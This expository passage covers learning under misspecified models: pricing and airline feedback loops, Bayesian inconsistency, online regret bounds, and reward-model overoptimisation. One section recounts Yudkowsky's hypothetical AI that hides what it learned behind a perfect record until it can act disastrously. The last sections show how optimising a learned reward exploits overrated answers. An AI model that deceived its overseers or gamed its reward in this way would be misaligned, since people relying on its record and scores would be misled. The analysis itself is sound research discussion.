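These figures all come from models, and staff at a real airline may well intervene before the spiral goes that far. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) shows a similar spiral in a warehouse whose forecasts ignore the sales it missed when stock ran out, but notes that this is unrealistic because any inventory manager would correct the forecasts by judgement. Estimating the missed sales is a sensible remedy there, but it would not have helped the first airline, which had counted every customer. *Newsvendor-type models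 with decision-dependent uncertainty* (Lee, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2012) examines the airline's mistake in stock ordering, where demand depends on the order but the model assumes it does not. In Eijken's simulations, a rule for setting protection levels that allows for customers switching between fares reduced the spiral but did not eliminate it.

### A straight line that finds the right price

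Besbes and Zeevi (2015), in *On the (Surprising) Sufficiency of Linear Models for Dynamic Pricing*, consider a seller who has one product and does not know its demand curve. The seller charges two nearby prices for a while, fits a straight line to the sales, moves to the price at which the line predicts the highest revenue, and repeats.

Suppose true weekly sales at price p are 1,000e^(−p), so revenue is highest at a price of 1. Suppose also that there is no noise and that the two test prices are very close together.

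| Current price | True sales | Line fitted there | Best price according to the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 199 − 50p | 2 |
| 2 | 135 | 406 − 135p | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 223 | 558 − 223p | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 287 | 645 − 287p | 1.125 |
| 1 | 368 | 736 − 368p | 1 |

The distance to the right price halves each time. The last line still describes overall demand poorly. It predicts no sales at a price of 2, where the seller would sell 135 units, but the seller has no reason to charge 2.

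To see why the procedure can stop only at the right price, write D(p) for true demand and D′(p) for its slope. A line α − βp fitted at two prices close to p has the true level and the true slope there:

α − βp = D(p) and −β = D′(p).

The revenue it predicts, p(α − βp), is highest at α/(2β). If the seller settles at a price s, then s = α/(2β), so α = 2βs and the line's level at s is βs. Putting in the true level and slope gives D(s) = −sD′(s), or

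D(s) + sD′(s) = 0.

The left side is the derivative of true revenue, pD(p), at s. The price therefore meets the first-order condition for a maximum of true revenue, although the seller computed it from a wrong curve.

For the price to settle, Besbes and Zeevi require that D(p)|D″(p)| / (2D′(p)²) be below 1 at every price allowed, where D″ measures curvature. Near the right price, each round multiplies the distance to it by roughly this number. The number is 0 for a straight line and 1/2 for the exponential curve. For an S-shaped logit curve, the condition holds if fewer than three quarters of customers would buy at every allowed price. Demand must also be stable over time, and revenue must have a single peak inside the allowed range. With two peaks, a seller could settle on the lower one, where the derivative of revenue is also zero.

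They also simulated 500 random demand curves of each kind with noisy sales. After 1,000 periods, the seller who fitted a straight line had earned 95 to 97% of the best possible revenue when demand was exponential and 92 to 96% when it was logit, depending on how far apart the test prices were. When demand really was linear, the seller earned 91 to 95%, so the wrong form cost little or nothing. With twice the noise and the test prices closest together, the seller did worse under logit demand, earning 80% compared with 91% under linear demand.

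The result fails if the line has only one adjustable number. Suppose the seller fixes the intercept α in advance and estimates only the slope. The line still passes through the latest sales figure, but its slope there is generally wrong. The price can then settle only where true sales equal α/2, whether or not that price maximizes revenue. In the example, an intercept of 1,000 correctly gives sales at a price of zero, but it leads to a price of 0.69 and a revenue loss of about 6%. An intercept of 200 is worse, because the price ends up alternating forever between about 2.00 and 3.09 even though the market doesn't change. Besbes and Zeevi warn that the seller may wrongly conclude that demand is shifting.

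Real sellers also face demand that changes with the season or the economy. In *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification*, Nambiar, Wang and Simchi-Levi point out that a wrong demand model can then make the estimates biased and inconsistent, meaning they stay wrong however much data the seller collects.

### Which errors new data correct

The airline and the seller with the fixed intercept have the same problem. Both fit the level of the outcome at the current decision but assume how the outcome would change if the decision changed. The airline assumes it would not change at all. New data correct the fitted level, and each correction makes the model look better without improving the decision. The best decision depends on the response, which the seller with two free parameters also estimates.

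The airline could have used its own records to estimate how full-fare sales responded to the number of reserved seats. Its protection level fell from 60 to 0, and a chart of full-fare sales against reserved seats would have shown that, over most of that range, each seat released sold for 100 instead of 400. The forecasting rule pooled sales from all the flights as if demand were fixed. On a real route, random demand and seasonal changes would make the pattern harder to see.

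Extrapolation is also less dangerous for someone who can try the decision, observe the outcome and refit. The seller moves from a price of 3 to 2 using a line fitted far from 2, but the next line uses sales at 2. The planner who approved an activity level of 5.17 from a line fitted between 0 and 1 could recover in the same way. Refitting a line near each new level would lead to 3.07, then 2.35, then 2.24, the correct answer. But the planner would first have caused harm of 26.7, when the limit was 5. An airline or a shop can usually recover from such a mistake, but NASA could not treat a launch at 31°F as a trial after which it would refit the model.

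### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a general definition of the resting points of such loops. Let Q(y | x) be the true probability of outcome y after action x, and let Q_θ(y | x) be its probability under the agent's model with parameters θ. They measure how badly the model fits the data from action x by

K(x, θ) = E[ln(Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x))],

where the average is over the outcomes that x really produces. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the model's probabilities for that action are exactly right. With normal noise of known size it is proportional to the squared gap between the true average and the model's average, so the best fit is the least-squares fit.

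An action x* is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if the agent can hold a belief about θ under which x* has the highest expected payoff, and this belief gives weight only to values of θ that minimise K(x*, θ). The action is therefore optimal under the model that best fits the data it generates. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the belief must be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the actions of an agent who learns by Bayes' rule settle down, they settle on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Reserving no seats is such an equilibrium for the airline, because zero demand best fits the resulting sales, and reserving no seats is the best response to zero demand.

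An equilibrium can also be a good decision. In one of the paper's examples, a worker whose tax rate rises with income chooses how hard to work. If the worker thinks tax is a fixed share of income, the fitted share is the average tax rate, which is lower than the rate on the last unit earned, so the worker works too much. If the worker instead fits a straight line with a free intercept, its slope matches the average marginal rate around the chosen income, and the worker chooses exactly the right effort. Both models are wrong, and as with the two sellers, the free intercept makes the difference. Random variation in income lets the worker estimate the slope, as the second price did for the seller.

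Some loops never settle on a single action. Nyarko showed this in 1991 for a monopolist with a misspecified demand model, and Esponda and Pouzo give a version with numbers. The monopolist can charge 2 or 10. True average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. The monopolist believes that average sales at price p are a − bp, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line with a = 42 and b = 4 fits both points exactly, but the monopolist has ruled out those values.

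While the monopolist charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. That line predicts sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at the high price, so the monopolist raises the price, but sales are only 2. Every allowed line that fits this figure predicts sales of at least 26.8 and revenue of at least 53.6 at the low price. Revenue is now 20, so the monopolist goes back to charging 2. If the monopolist ignored past data each time, this cycle would repeat forever.

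With accumulated data, the only equilibrium is a mixture in which the monopolist charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one. The monopolist then believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3, so both prices seem to earn 66.7. This belief is wrong about sales at both prices, but average revenue is also 66.7, only 2% below the revenue from always charging 2.

### Agents that suspect their model

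The agents so far revise their parameters but never doubt the form of the model. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, uses a coin example to show that such an agent can do worse than if it did nothing. In each round the agent can bet on heads or tails, winning or losing 1, or stay out and get 0. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two possible chances of heads, 90% and 40%. Because 40% fits the data better, the agent becomes certain of it and bets on tails forever. It expects to gain 0.2 a round but loses 0.2 on average. The bets do not affect the coin, so the misspecified model causes this loss without any feedback from decisions to data.

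Lanzani's alternative is an agent who judges each action by a cautious value,

min over p of { E_p[payoff] + R(p, q)/λ }.

Here q is the fitted model, p is any other distribution of outcomes, and R is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q. The agent considers distributions that are less favourable than the model predicts, but penalises those that are far from it. A larger λ makes the penalty smaller and the agent more cautious. The agent sets λ to the model's average misfit per observation divided by a constant c, so it becomes more cautious if the model keeps fitting badly and less cautious if the model fits well.

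In the coin example the average misfit tends to 0.081, and the agent stops betting if c is below 0.2. This agent is safe but not right, since betting on heads would earn 0.2 a round.

Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, an agent of this kind earns at least about as much as the safest action guarantees, and does nearly as well as possible if the model is nearly correct. In some problems, rules that react much more weakly or much more strongly to misfit fail one of these two tests. An agent who is too lenient about a wrong model can settle only at a Berk-Nash equilibrium, while one who is too demanding prepares for the worst outcome that the model does not rule out. The moderate agent may never settle, because taking an action that the model explains well restores the agent's confidence in the model, and the agent then returns to a riskier action. Caution can make some biases worse, but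 in the tax example it reduces the excess work. Lanzani links this reduction to survey evidence that about 40% of people hold beliefs matching the oversimplified tax schedule, while fewer act on them.

The guarantee covers only problems in which the same model fits best whatever the agent does, so it does not cover the airline. Caution based on misfit would not help the airline anyway. Once the airline reserves no seats, its forecasts are correct, so the average misfit shrinks towards zero and the caution decreases with it.

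### Price experiments and their cost

An agent whose model fits perfectly at the current decision can find the model's error only by trying a different decision, as the seller does by testing a second price. A test near the best price loses little revenue because the revenue curve is flat at its peak. With sales of 1,000e^(−p), charging 1.1 instead of the best price of 1 loses 0.5% of revenue, and charging 1.2 loses 1.8%. Doubling the price change roughly quadruples the loss.

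But when the test price is close to the current one, noise can hide the small difference in sales. Suppose a stage lasts n periods and the two prices differ by δ. Up to constants, the test loses nδ² in revenue. The estimated slope, and therefore the next price, is off by about 1/(δ√n), which loses about 1/δ² over another n periods. The two losses are equal when δ is n^(−1/4), and each is then about √n.

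Besbes and Zeevi use this spacing, make each stage longer than the last, and fit each line only to the latest stage. They prove that the total loss over T periods is at most a constant times (log T)²√T. Ignoring the logarithm, a seller who stays in the market 100 times as long loses ten times as much in total and a tenth as much per period. They cite a proof by Harrison and colleagues that no pricing policy can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than √T, even if the seller knows that demand is a straight line. Most of the loss from learning therefore comes from experimenting amid noise, and a seller with the correct functional form would face it too.

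Experiments help only if the model can represent what they show. Nyarko's monopolist keeps returning to both prices but never learns the demand at either, because the model excludes the correct demand line. Dai (2025), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, tests Thompson sampling, a popular method with built-in experimentation. It draws a parameter value at random from the current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that value were true. Dai's agent assumes that reward is a parabola in the action, but the true curve has either a kink or a dip around its supposed peak. In repeated simulations, the estimates settled at several different values, and average regret levelled off above zero, whereas with the correct form it would have kept shrinking. Dai still considers the method's performance fairly robust to the error. The agent fitted one parabola to its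 whole history, while the line in Besbes and Zeevi's proof has to match demand only around the latest price.

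## Bayesian regression when none of the candidate models is true

A Bayesian analyst assigns a probability to each model on a list of candidates and revises the probabilities as data arrive. If the true model is on the list, the analyst usually ends up believing it. Otherwise, the probabilities usually still concentrate on one model, and the analyst becomes almost certain of something false. Machine-learning researchers have an alternative called online learning, which guarantees only that a forecaster will do nearly as well as the best model on the list, whether or not any of them is true.

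### Where belief ends up

After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior probability by the likelihood (the probability the model gave to that observation), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A model whose prior probability is zero stays at zero, however badly the other models predict.

Robert Berk worked out in 1966 what happens when every model on the list is wrong. Under suitable conditions, belief concentrates on the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, the same measure of misfit as in Berk-Nash equilibrium, which takes half its name from this result. For a model M that gives outcome y probability M(y) when the true probability is P(y), it is

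K(M) = E[ln(P(y) / M(y))].

When the list of models is short and the observations are independent, each observation adds ln(A(y)/B(y)) to the log odds of model A against model B. This quantity averages K(B) − K(A), so the odds in favour of the closer model grow exponentially.

With normal noise of known size, the closest line is the least-squares line. A Bayesian planner who considers only straight lines and sees data from the parabola therefore becomes more and more certain of the line x − 1/6 and approves a level of 5.17.

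### The closest model can give the worse decision

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to insure its warehouses against floods. A flood would destroy a warehouse, and insurance costs 1% of the warehouse's value per year. The firm has two models of the weather.

| | Dry year | Wet year | Flood | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0 |
| Model A | 60% | 39.5% | 0.5% | 0.073 |
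| Model B | 35% | 60% | 5% | 0.135 |

After 1,000 independent yearly records, the odds in favour of A will nearly always exceed a million to one. Under A, the expected flood loss is 0.5% of a warehouse's value, so insurance looks too expensive. The true expected loss is 5%, and the firm's regret is 4% of the value per year. Model B is badly wrong about dry and wet years, but a firm that believed it would buy the insurance.

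The divergence does not depend on what a warehouse is worth. If the warehouses were a thousand times as valuable, the regret would be a thousand times as large, but the firm's confidence in A would be the same. Lanzani's gambler made the same kind of mistake when he became certain of the closer of two wrong coins and bet on the wrong side.

### Fifty perfect observations that spoil a forecast

The posterior does not always concentrate on the closest model in a reasonable time. The best-known demonstration is an experiment in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017). In its simplest version, the average outcome is zero at every input. The computer tosses a coin for each observation. On heads, it draws an input between −1 and 1 and sets the outcome to zero plus normal noise. On tails, it records an input of 0 and an outcome of exactly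 0. The Bayesian analyst averages over polynomials of degree 0 to 50, all of which assume the same amount of noise at every input.

The model class contained the right curve, a flat line, and the prior gave it substantial probability. Only the assumption about noise was wrong. The planner with the parabola made a different mistake, using a model class that did not contain the right curve.

With 100 observations, about 50 of which were noiseless and lay exactly on the true curve, the Bayesian prediction was a wavy curve that followed the noise in the rest. It was less wild than a least-squares polynomial but still predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen left out the noiseless points, the same method did very well with half the data, so the noiseless points had caused the bad predictions.

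Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment used 50 inputs, but only the first four affected the outcome, each with a coefficient of 0.1. In the control condition, the noise had a variance of 1/40 at every point. In the second condition, half the points had no noise and the rest had noise with a variance of 1/20, so the average variance was the same. The lowest mean squared error any method could reach was 1/40 in both conditions. Averaged over 30 runs, Bayesian predictions were excellent in the control condition. In the second condition, most of the posterior probability went to models with far too many inputs. The squared errors were large, and larger than the posterior implied. Accuracy recovered only at very large sample sizes, and recovery took even more data when there were 100 inputs instead of 50. The researchers infer that accuracy would never recover with an unlimited supply of inputs,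 but they did not prove this.

The researchers describe their design as "evilly chosen". Adding a little noise to the noiseless points reduced the effect but did not remove it. A prior that other statisticians had recommended coped when half the points were noiseless, but failed when the share was somewhat higher. Common non-Bayesian model selection methods, including cross-validation, had severe problems with the same data.

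### How an average of bad models can score well

The theorems that extend Berk's result to large model classes need conditions that this experiment violates. The problem is that a Bayesian prediction averages over models, and the average need not resemble any of them. Every model in the class has the same noise level at all inputs. But many wavy polynomials pass close to zero at an input of 0 and disagree elsewhere, so their averaged prediction is narrow at 0 and wide elsewhere. This roughly matches the true pattern of the noise, which no single model in the class can reproduce.

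Bayes' rule gives more weight to models that assign the data a higher probability. The weighted average of the models' predictions gives the data a higher probability than the best single model does, even though most of the models in it are poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In one run, the average's lead over the best model after about 90 observations was so large that it would have had a probability below e⁻³⁰, about one in ten trillion, if the analyst's assumptions had been correct.

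A theorem by Andrew Barron guarantees that the averaged prediction does well on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed outcome, and it did so here. Its squared error was still bad because a good logarithmic score implies a good squared error only for distributions inside the model class. In a longer version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) accept that ordinary Bayesian updating is fine for someone who cares only about the logarithmic score, but few decisions depend on that score alone.

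### Learning more slowly

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule:

new probability ∝ prior probability × likelihood^η.

A learning rate of η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 the analyst learns nothing from the data. If the data favour one model over another by 1,000 to 1, a learning rate of 0.4 reduces this to 1,000^0.4, or about 16 to 1.

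In the simplest case, an analyst estimates an average and assumes the noise has half its true standard deviation. Each observation then contains only a quarter of the information the analyst assumes, and setting η = 1/4 corrects this exactly. In the harder experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen show that below some critical η, the slowed-down update is the same as ordinary updating in a different, correctly specified model. The usual convergence theorems then apply, though a smaller η also means slower learning.

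The critical value depends on the unknown truth, so the analyst has to estimate η. Ordinary Bayesian estimation tends to give a value near 1, because hypercompression gives fast learning a good score. The SafeBayes algorithm uses a different score. For each of 25 values of η between 1 and 1/256, it goes through the data in order. At each step, it updates on the observations so far and computes the expected loss from predicting the next observation with one model drawn at random from the posterior, rather than with the average of them all. It selects the η with the smallest total expected loss.

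The difference matters when models disagree. Suppose two equally probable models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the outcome that occurs next. Their averaged prediction is 0.5, which has a logarithmic loss of 0.69, while the average of their separate losses is 1.20. SafeBayes uses the average of the separate losses, so a collection of bad models does not score better because its combined prediction is good.

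In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many observations as in the control condition to reach the same accuracy, as one would expect, because half of them contained almost no information. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than ordinary updating. The 2014 version also explains the limits of the supporting theorem, which assumes that the probabilities any two models give the same outcome differ by at most a fixed factor. The theorem applies to an average of the posteriors at all sample sizes so far, rather than the latest posterior alone.

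### Later tests of the remedy

De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, found the same failure with other standard priors and with logistic regression. In one of their simulations, the error of the ordinary methods at first grew as data accumulated. On real data, SafeBayes had a mean squared error 2% lower than ordinary updating for daily temperatures in Seattle and 5% lower for air pollution in London. These gains are useful but much smaller than those in the simulations. De Heide and colleagues describe the algorithm as "computationally very slow". Their theorem allows the model's assumptions about noise to be badly wrong as long as extreme outcomes are rare enough, but it requires the class to contain the true regression function.

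Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested what happens without that requirement. They compared SafeBayes with three other ways to choose η. Holmes and Walker's method matches the information gained from the data to the gain expected if the model were correct. Lyddon and colleagues' method matches the posterior to a form of resampling. Syring and Martin's method adjusts η until the intervals have the right coverage in resampled data. Martin helped to invent this last method, so he had some stake in the result.

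In one test, the assumed line was correct but the noise varied greatly with one input. In the other, patients reported whether a treatment had helped, and the analyst wanted to find the value of a diagnostic measure above which most patients feel better. The analyst assumed a logistic curve, but the true curve had a different shape. The table shows the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value under the most severe misspecification of each kind.

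| Way of choosing η | Wrong noise, 100 observations | Wrong noise, 400 | Wrong curve, 100 | Wrong curve, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 98% | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 87% | 84% | 75% | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 80% | 81% | 73% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 38% | 69% | 73% | 24% |

When the curve is wrong, every method gets worse as data accumulate. At 400 patients, the estimated cut-off was typically off by 0.5, but the intervals extended only about 0.35 to either side. A learning rate changes the spread of the analyst's beliefs but hardly moves their centre, so it cannot correct an estimate that converges to the wrong value.

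Dropping the logistic curve did help. Wu and Martin replaced the likelihood with the number of patients each possible cut-off misclassified. With Syring and Martin's choice of η, 96% of the intervals contained the true cut-off, though they were nearly three times as wide. With SafeBayes, only 62% did. This is the same idea as fitting a model to the decision, and it works for the same reason.

Later work has narrowed the case for tuning the learning rate η. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves that the rate has no meaningful effect on predictions once the sample is large enough for belief to concentrate. Predictive accuracy then gives no guidance on which rate to choose, as *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes. This result is compatible with the 2017 experiment, where the damage occurred before belief had concentrated.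 Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, found that lowering the rate helped only up to a point, and proposed finding that point by checking whether data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data. But *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that this check cannot distinguish between learning rates in the standard linear model with normal noise.

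For the planner with the parabola, any fixed η above zero leads to the same line in the end.

### A guarantee that needs no true model

In each round of online learning, N advisers make recommendations, the learner acts, and everyone then finds out the loss, between 0 and 1, that each recommendation would have caused. The advisers can be people, regression models or fixed rules. In this field, "regret" means the learner's total loss over all T rounds minus that of the adviser with the lowest total loss.

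A standard method gives each adviser the weight e^(−η × loss so far) and follows one adviser at random, with chances proportional to the weights. Let W be the sum of the weights, L the learner's expected total loss and L_best the best adviser's total loss. W starts at N and can never end below the best adviser's own weight. Because losses lie between 0 and 1, ln W also falls in each round by at least η times the learner's expected loss, less η²/8. Adding up the rounds gives

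−η L_best ≤ ln W ≤ ln N − ηL + η²T/8,

and therefore

L − L_best ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √((T ln N)/2). The bound requires no assumption about where the data come from, so it holds even if an opponent who knows the method picks the outcomes, provided the opponent cannot foresee the random draws.

With 1,000 advisers and 10,000 rounds, the bound is √(10,000 × 6.91 / 2), or about 186. If the best adviser loses 2,000 in total, the learner's expected loss is at most 2,186, or 0.219 per round compared with the adviser's 0.200. With a billion advisers, the bound rises only to 322.

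The weights follow the same formula as slowed-down Bayesian updating, with an arbitrary loss in place of the logarithmic one. Ordinary Bayesian updating also has a guarantee that holds for any data. With equal priors on N fixed models, the averaged prediction assigns the data at least 1/N of the probability that the best model assigns them, so its total logarithmic loss exceeds that model's by at most ln N. For 1,000 models, this limit is 6.9, however many observations there are. The guarantee covers only logarithmic loss, so it did not limit the squared errors in the 2017 experiment.

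### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound limits the learner's loss only relative to the best adviser's. If all 1,000 advisers are useless and the best loses 5,000 in 10,000 rounds, the learner may lose 5,186 and still satisfy the bound.

The comparison also uses the events that occurred, which may depend on what the learner did. For example, once the airline reserves no seats for full-fare passengers, it records no full-fare sales, so an adviser who forecasts no full-fare demand is scored as correct every time.

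Losses must have a known upper limit, and the bound grows in proportion to it. Suppose a loss of 1 stands for losing a space shuttle and its crew, and ordinary losses are around a millionth of that. A bound of 186 over 10,000 launches then permits 186 more lost shuttles than the best adviser would have lost. That averages less than 2% per launch, which is still unsafe. For a single decision with two advisers, the bound is 0.59, which is worse than the 0.5 guaranteed by tossing a coin between them. The method learns from its mistakes, so it is of little use when the first serious mistake ends the sequence.

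### The dispute between Steinhardt and Yudkowsky

In his 2014 LessWrong essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Jacob Steinhardt rejected the claim that frequentist methods, which are judged by how they perform over possible data sets instead of by degrees of belief, must assume a correct model. His counterexample was online learning, which he counted as frequentist. He wrote that it assumes "at least one model in the class has a small error" and guarantees that "my error will be nearly as small". He argued that the corresponding Bayesian assumption is that the prior generated the data, which is hardly ever true.

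Steinhardt also played down two classic arguments for Bayesian reasoning. One is that a person whose beliefs violate the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. He replied that he would rather work on matching reality than on being consistent. The other is a theorem that for any non-Bayesian decision rule, some Bayesian rule does at least as well in every possible world. He objected that the theorem does not identify the better rule, and that many Bayesian rules are terrible.

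Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Bayesianism is "a coherent background epistemology" rather than a toolbox of algorithms. He argued that when a frequentist method works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. He would abandon this view only if shown a case where Bayesianism gives the wrong answer even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge.

Steinhardt and Yudkowsky were largely defending different claims. Steinhardt's mathematical claim is correct, and Yudkowsky did not refute it. Yudkowsky's standard is reasonable for a theory of ideal reasoning, but requiring "well-calibrated prior knowledge" excludes misspecification from the start. The 2017 experiment does not meet his standard either, since a Bayesian who had allowed the noise to vary with the input could have avoided the failure. It does show that an analyst with respectable priors and a standard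 model can do very badly, and the analyst cannot learn from background epistemology which assumption to relax.

Yudkowsky's second objection was to guarantees based on past performance. He imagined an AI that had learned to produce smiles and had always done so by making people happy. Once it was intelligent enough, it would conceal what it had learned, and once it had the means, it would cover the universe in tiny smiley faces. Its record would be perfect until then. This is a sound objection to relying on a regret bound, which limits total loss over many rounds but still allows one disastrous round. Steinhardt thought that any agent intelligent enough to be functional would cope with changed conditions, and a commenter pointed out that humans often fail to. But the AI in Yudkowsky's story copes perfectly well and misleads the people relying on its record.

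The objection also applies to Bayesians. If "make people happy" and "make smiles" predict the same past data, every likelihood ratio between them is 1, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds. Steinhardt wrote that being Bayesian "just ignores" the more general problem that, for any hypothesis, there is another that agrees with it up to now and predicts disaster from the next action.

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt made similar practical proposals. Yudkowsky suggested a Bayesian AI that asks its programmers when it is unsure what they want, and Steinhardt an online learner that can ask at a small loss, such as 0.001 per question. Suppose a disaster is a loss of 1 and asking always prevents it. A Bayesian machine should then ask whenever it assigns disaster a probability above 1 in 1,000. If the disaster is a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 1 in a million. Past data don't determine the size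 of the loss or, in this case, the probability of disaster. Steinhardt admitted that his version needs an upper bound on the regret of acting without asking, and he had no method for finding one.

Later work has tried to relax the Bayesian assumption without giving up the framework. In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced on the same forum in 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It can describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified, and the agent chooses the action whose worst average outcome across the set is best. The truth has to fit only one of these partial descriptions, which is a much weaker requirement than appearing on a list of complete models. But the agent is protected only against possibilities that the set includes, and if the set is very wide, every action can look equally bad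 in the worst case.

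## Optimising a learned reward function

The smile-making AI in Yudkowsky's argument was imaginary, but developers do train language models to score highly on a *reward model*, a regression function fitted to human judgements. Every reward model makes errors on some answers, and training searches for the answers with the highest predicted reward. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so a harder search also finds more overrated answers.

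### From human comparisons to a score

Developers usually ask people which of two answers they prefer, then fit the Bradley-Terry model to the replies:

P(a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. This is the logistic curve from the O-ring analysis, with a difference in rewards in place of temperature. An answer with a reward 1 higher than its rival's wins 73% of comparisons, and one with a reward 3 higher wins 95%. A neural network computes the reward from the text of the answer, and developers fit its parameters by maximum likelihood.

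Developers then use the rewards in one of two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. The base model is the language model before this training.

### Why search turns up the errors

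Suppose one in 1,000 of the base model's answers is bad but gets the top score, and the reward model scores all the others correctly. Best-of-n selection then picks a bad answer whenever the n samples include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 1% for the best of 10, 63% for the best of 1,000 and 99% for the best of 5,000. A developer who checked the reward model on 100 random answers would have about a 90% chance of finding no errors.

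The average-error guarantee for regret applies here, but it weakens quickly as best-of-n selection draws more samples. Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, and the bad answers are worth 0 but score 1. The reward model's mean squared error is then 0.001. Best-of-n can choose an answer only if it is among the n samples, so it chooses any given answer at most n times as often as the base model produces it. The average gap between the chosen answer's score and its true value is therefore at most √(0.001n). For n = 10, this bound is 0.1 and the actual gap is 0.01. For n = 1,000, the bound is 1, the whole range of values, and the actual gap is 0.63.

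Reinforcement learning has no such cap, so training can turn an answer that the base model would give once in a billion times into the usual answer. If the reward model overrates only that answer, its mean squared error on the base model's answers is one in a billion, yet the trained system loses everything it could have gained. Optimising a reward model that has a low error on the training distribution can therefore lead to the largest possible regret.

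Either of two conditions restores a guarantee on the worst-case harm. The first is that the reward model's uniform error, meaning its largest error on any answer, is small. The second is that the trained system gives no answer more than a fixed number of times as often as the base model does, and the reward model's mean squared error is small compared with the inverse of that number. Developers usually impose a weaker constraint than this limit on how often the system gives each answer.

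### What a penalty for leaving the base model permits

The usual restraint is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the base model. Training then maximises

average score − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Here the KL divergence is the average logarithm of how much more often the trained model gives its answers than the base model does. Best-of-n selection has a KL of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 7.5 for the best of 5,000.

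Limiting this average does not limit the largest ratio. If the base model gives a particular answer once in a billion times and the trained model gives it 1% of the time, the ratio is ten million, but the KL can be as low as 0.15. Whether that is dangerous depends on how high such a rare answer can score.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In the paper, the score is the true value plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

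Their proof moves a little probability to answers with extreme scores. Suppose the base model's average score is 0 and the trained model gives answers scoring above t with probability 10/t. The average score then rises by at least about 10, whatever t is. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the base model's probability of a score above t is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is e^−t (light-tailed).

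| Threshold t | Share of answers above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the trained model can reach the same average score while its KL shrinks towards zero. The same is true if 10 is replaced by any larger number, so no penalty, however strong, rules out an arbitrarily high score. If true value is light-tailed, its average hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. The system then scores extremely well but is no more useful than the base model.

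Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors have light tails, true value keeps rising as the penalty weakens, provided the errors are independent of true value and true value has no upper limit. For example, if true value and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, half of any gain in score is a gain in true value. At a KL of 8, the best policy gains 5.7 in score and 2.8 in true value, and at a KL of 32 both gains double.

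Independence is a strong assumption, and an error that is zero on average is no substitute for it. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, excellent and terrible answers get exact scores, and answers within 1 of the average get an error with a standard deviation of 2. An extreme score then nearly always belongs to an ordinary answer with a lucky error. However high the developer sets the bar, the average true value of the answers that clear it does not grow beyond 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the better of the ordinary answers need slightly less luck.)

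The same researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that the scores of 16,000 chatbot answers were roughly normal. They also searched directly for word sequences that one of the models overrated. The best one they found scored only about 1.9 above the chatbot's average. The chatbot was so unlikely to produce it that giving it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13, and the average score would have risen by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2,000 possible sequences. Even in the heavy-tailed case, the theorem shows only that useless high-scoring policies exist near the base model. Whether training finds one depends on how the training proceeds.

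### The square-root-of-d theorem

So far the reward model has been fixed. A learner who could test answers and see their true rewards might hope to do much better. Suppose the learner describes each answer with d numbers, called features, and knows that some weighted sum of the features predicts every reward to within e. It does not know the weights, and there are too many answers to test them all.

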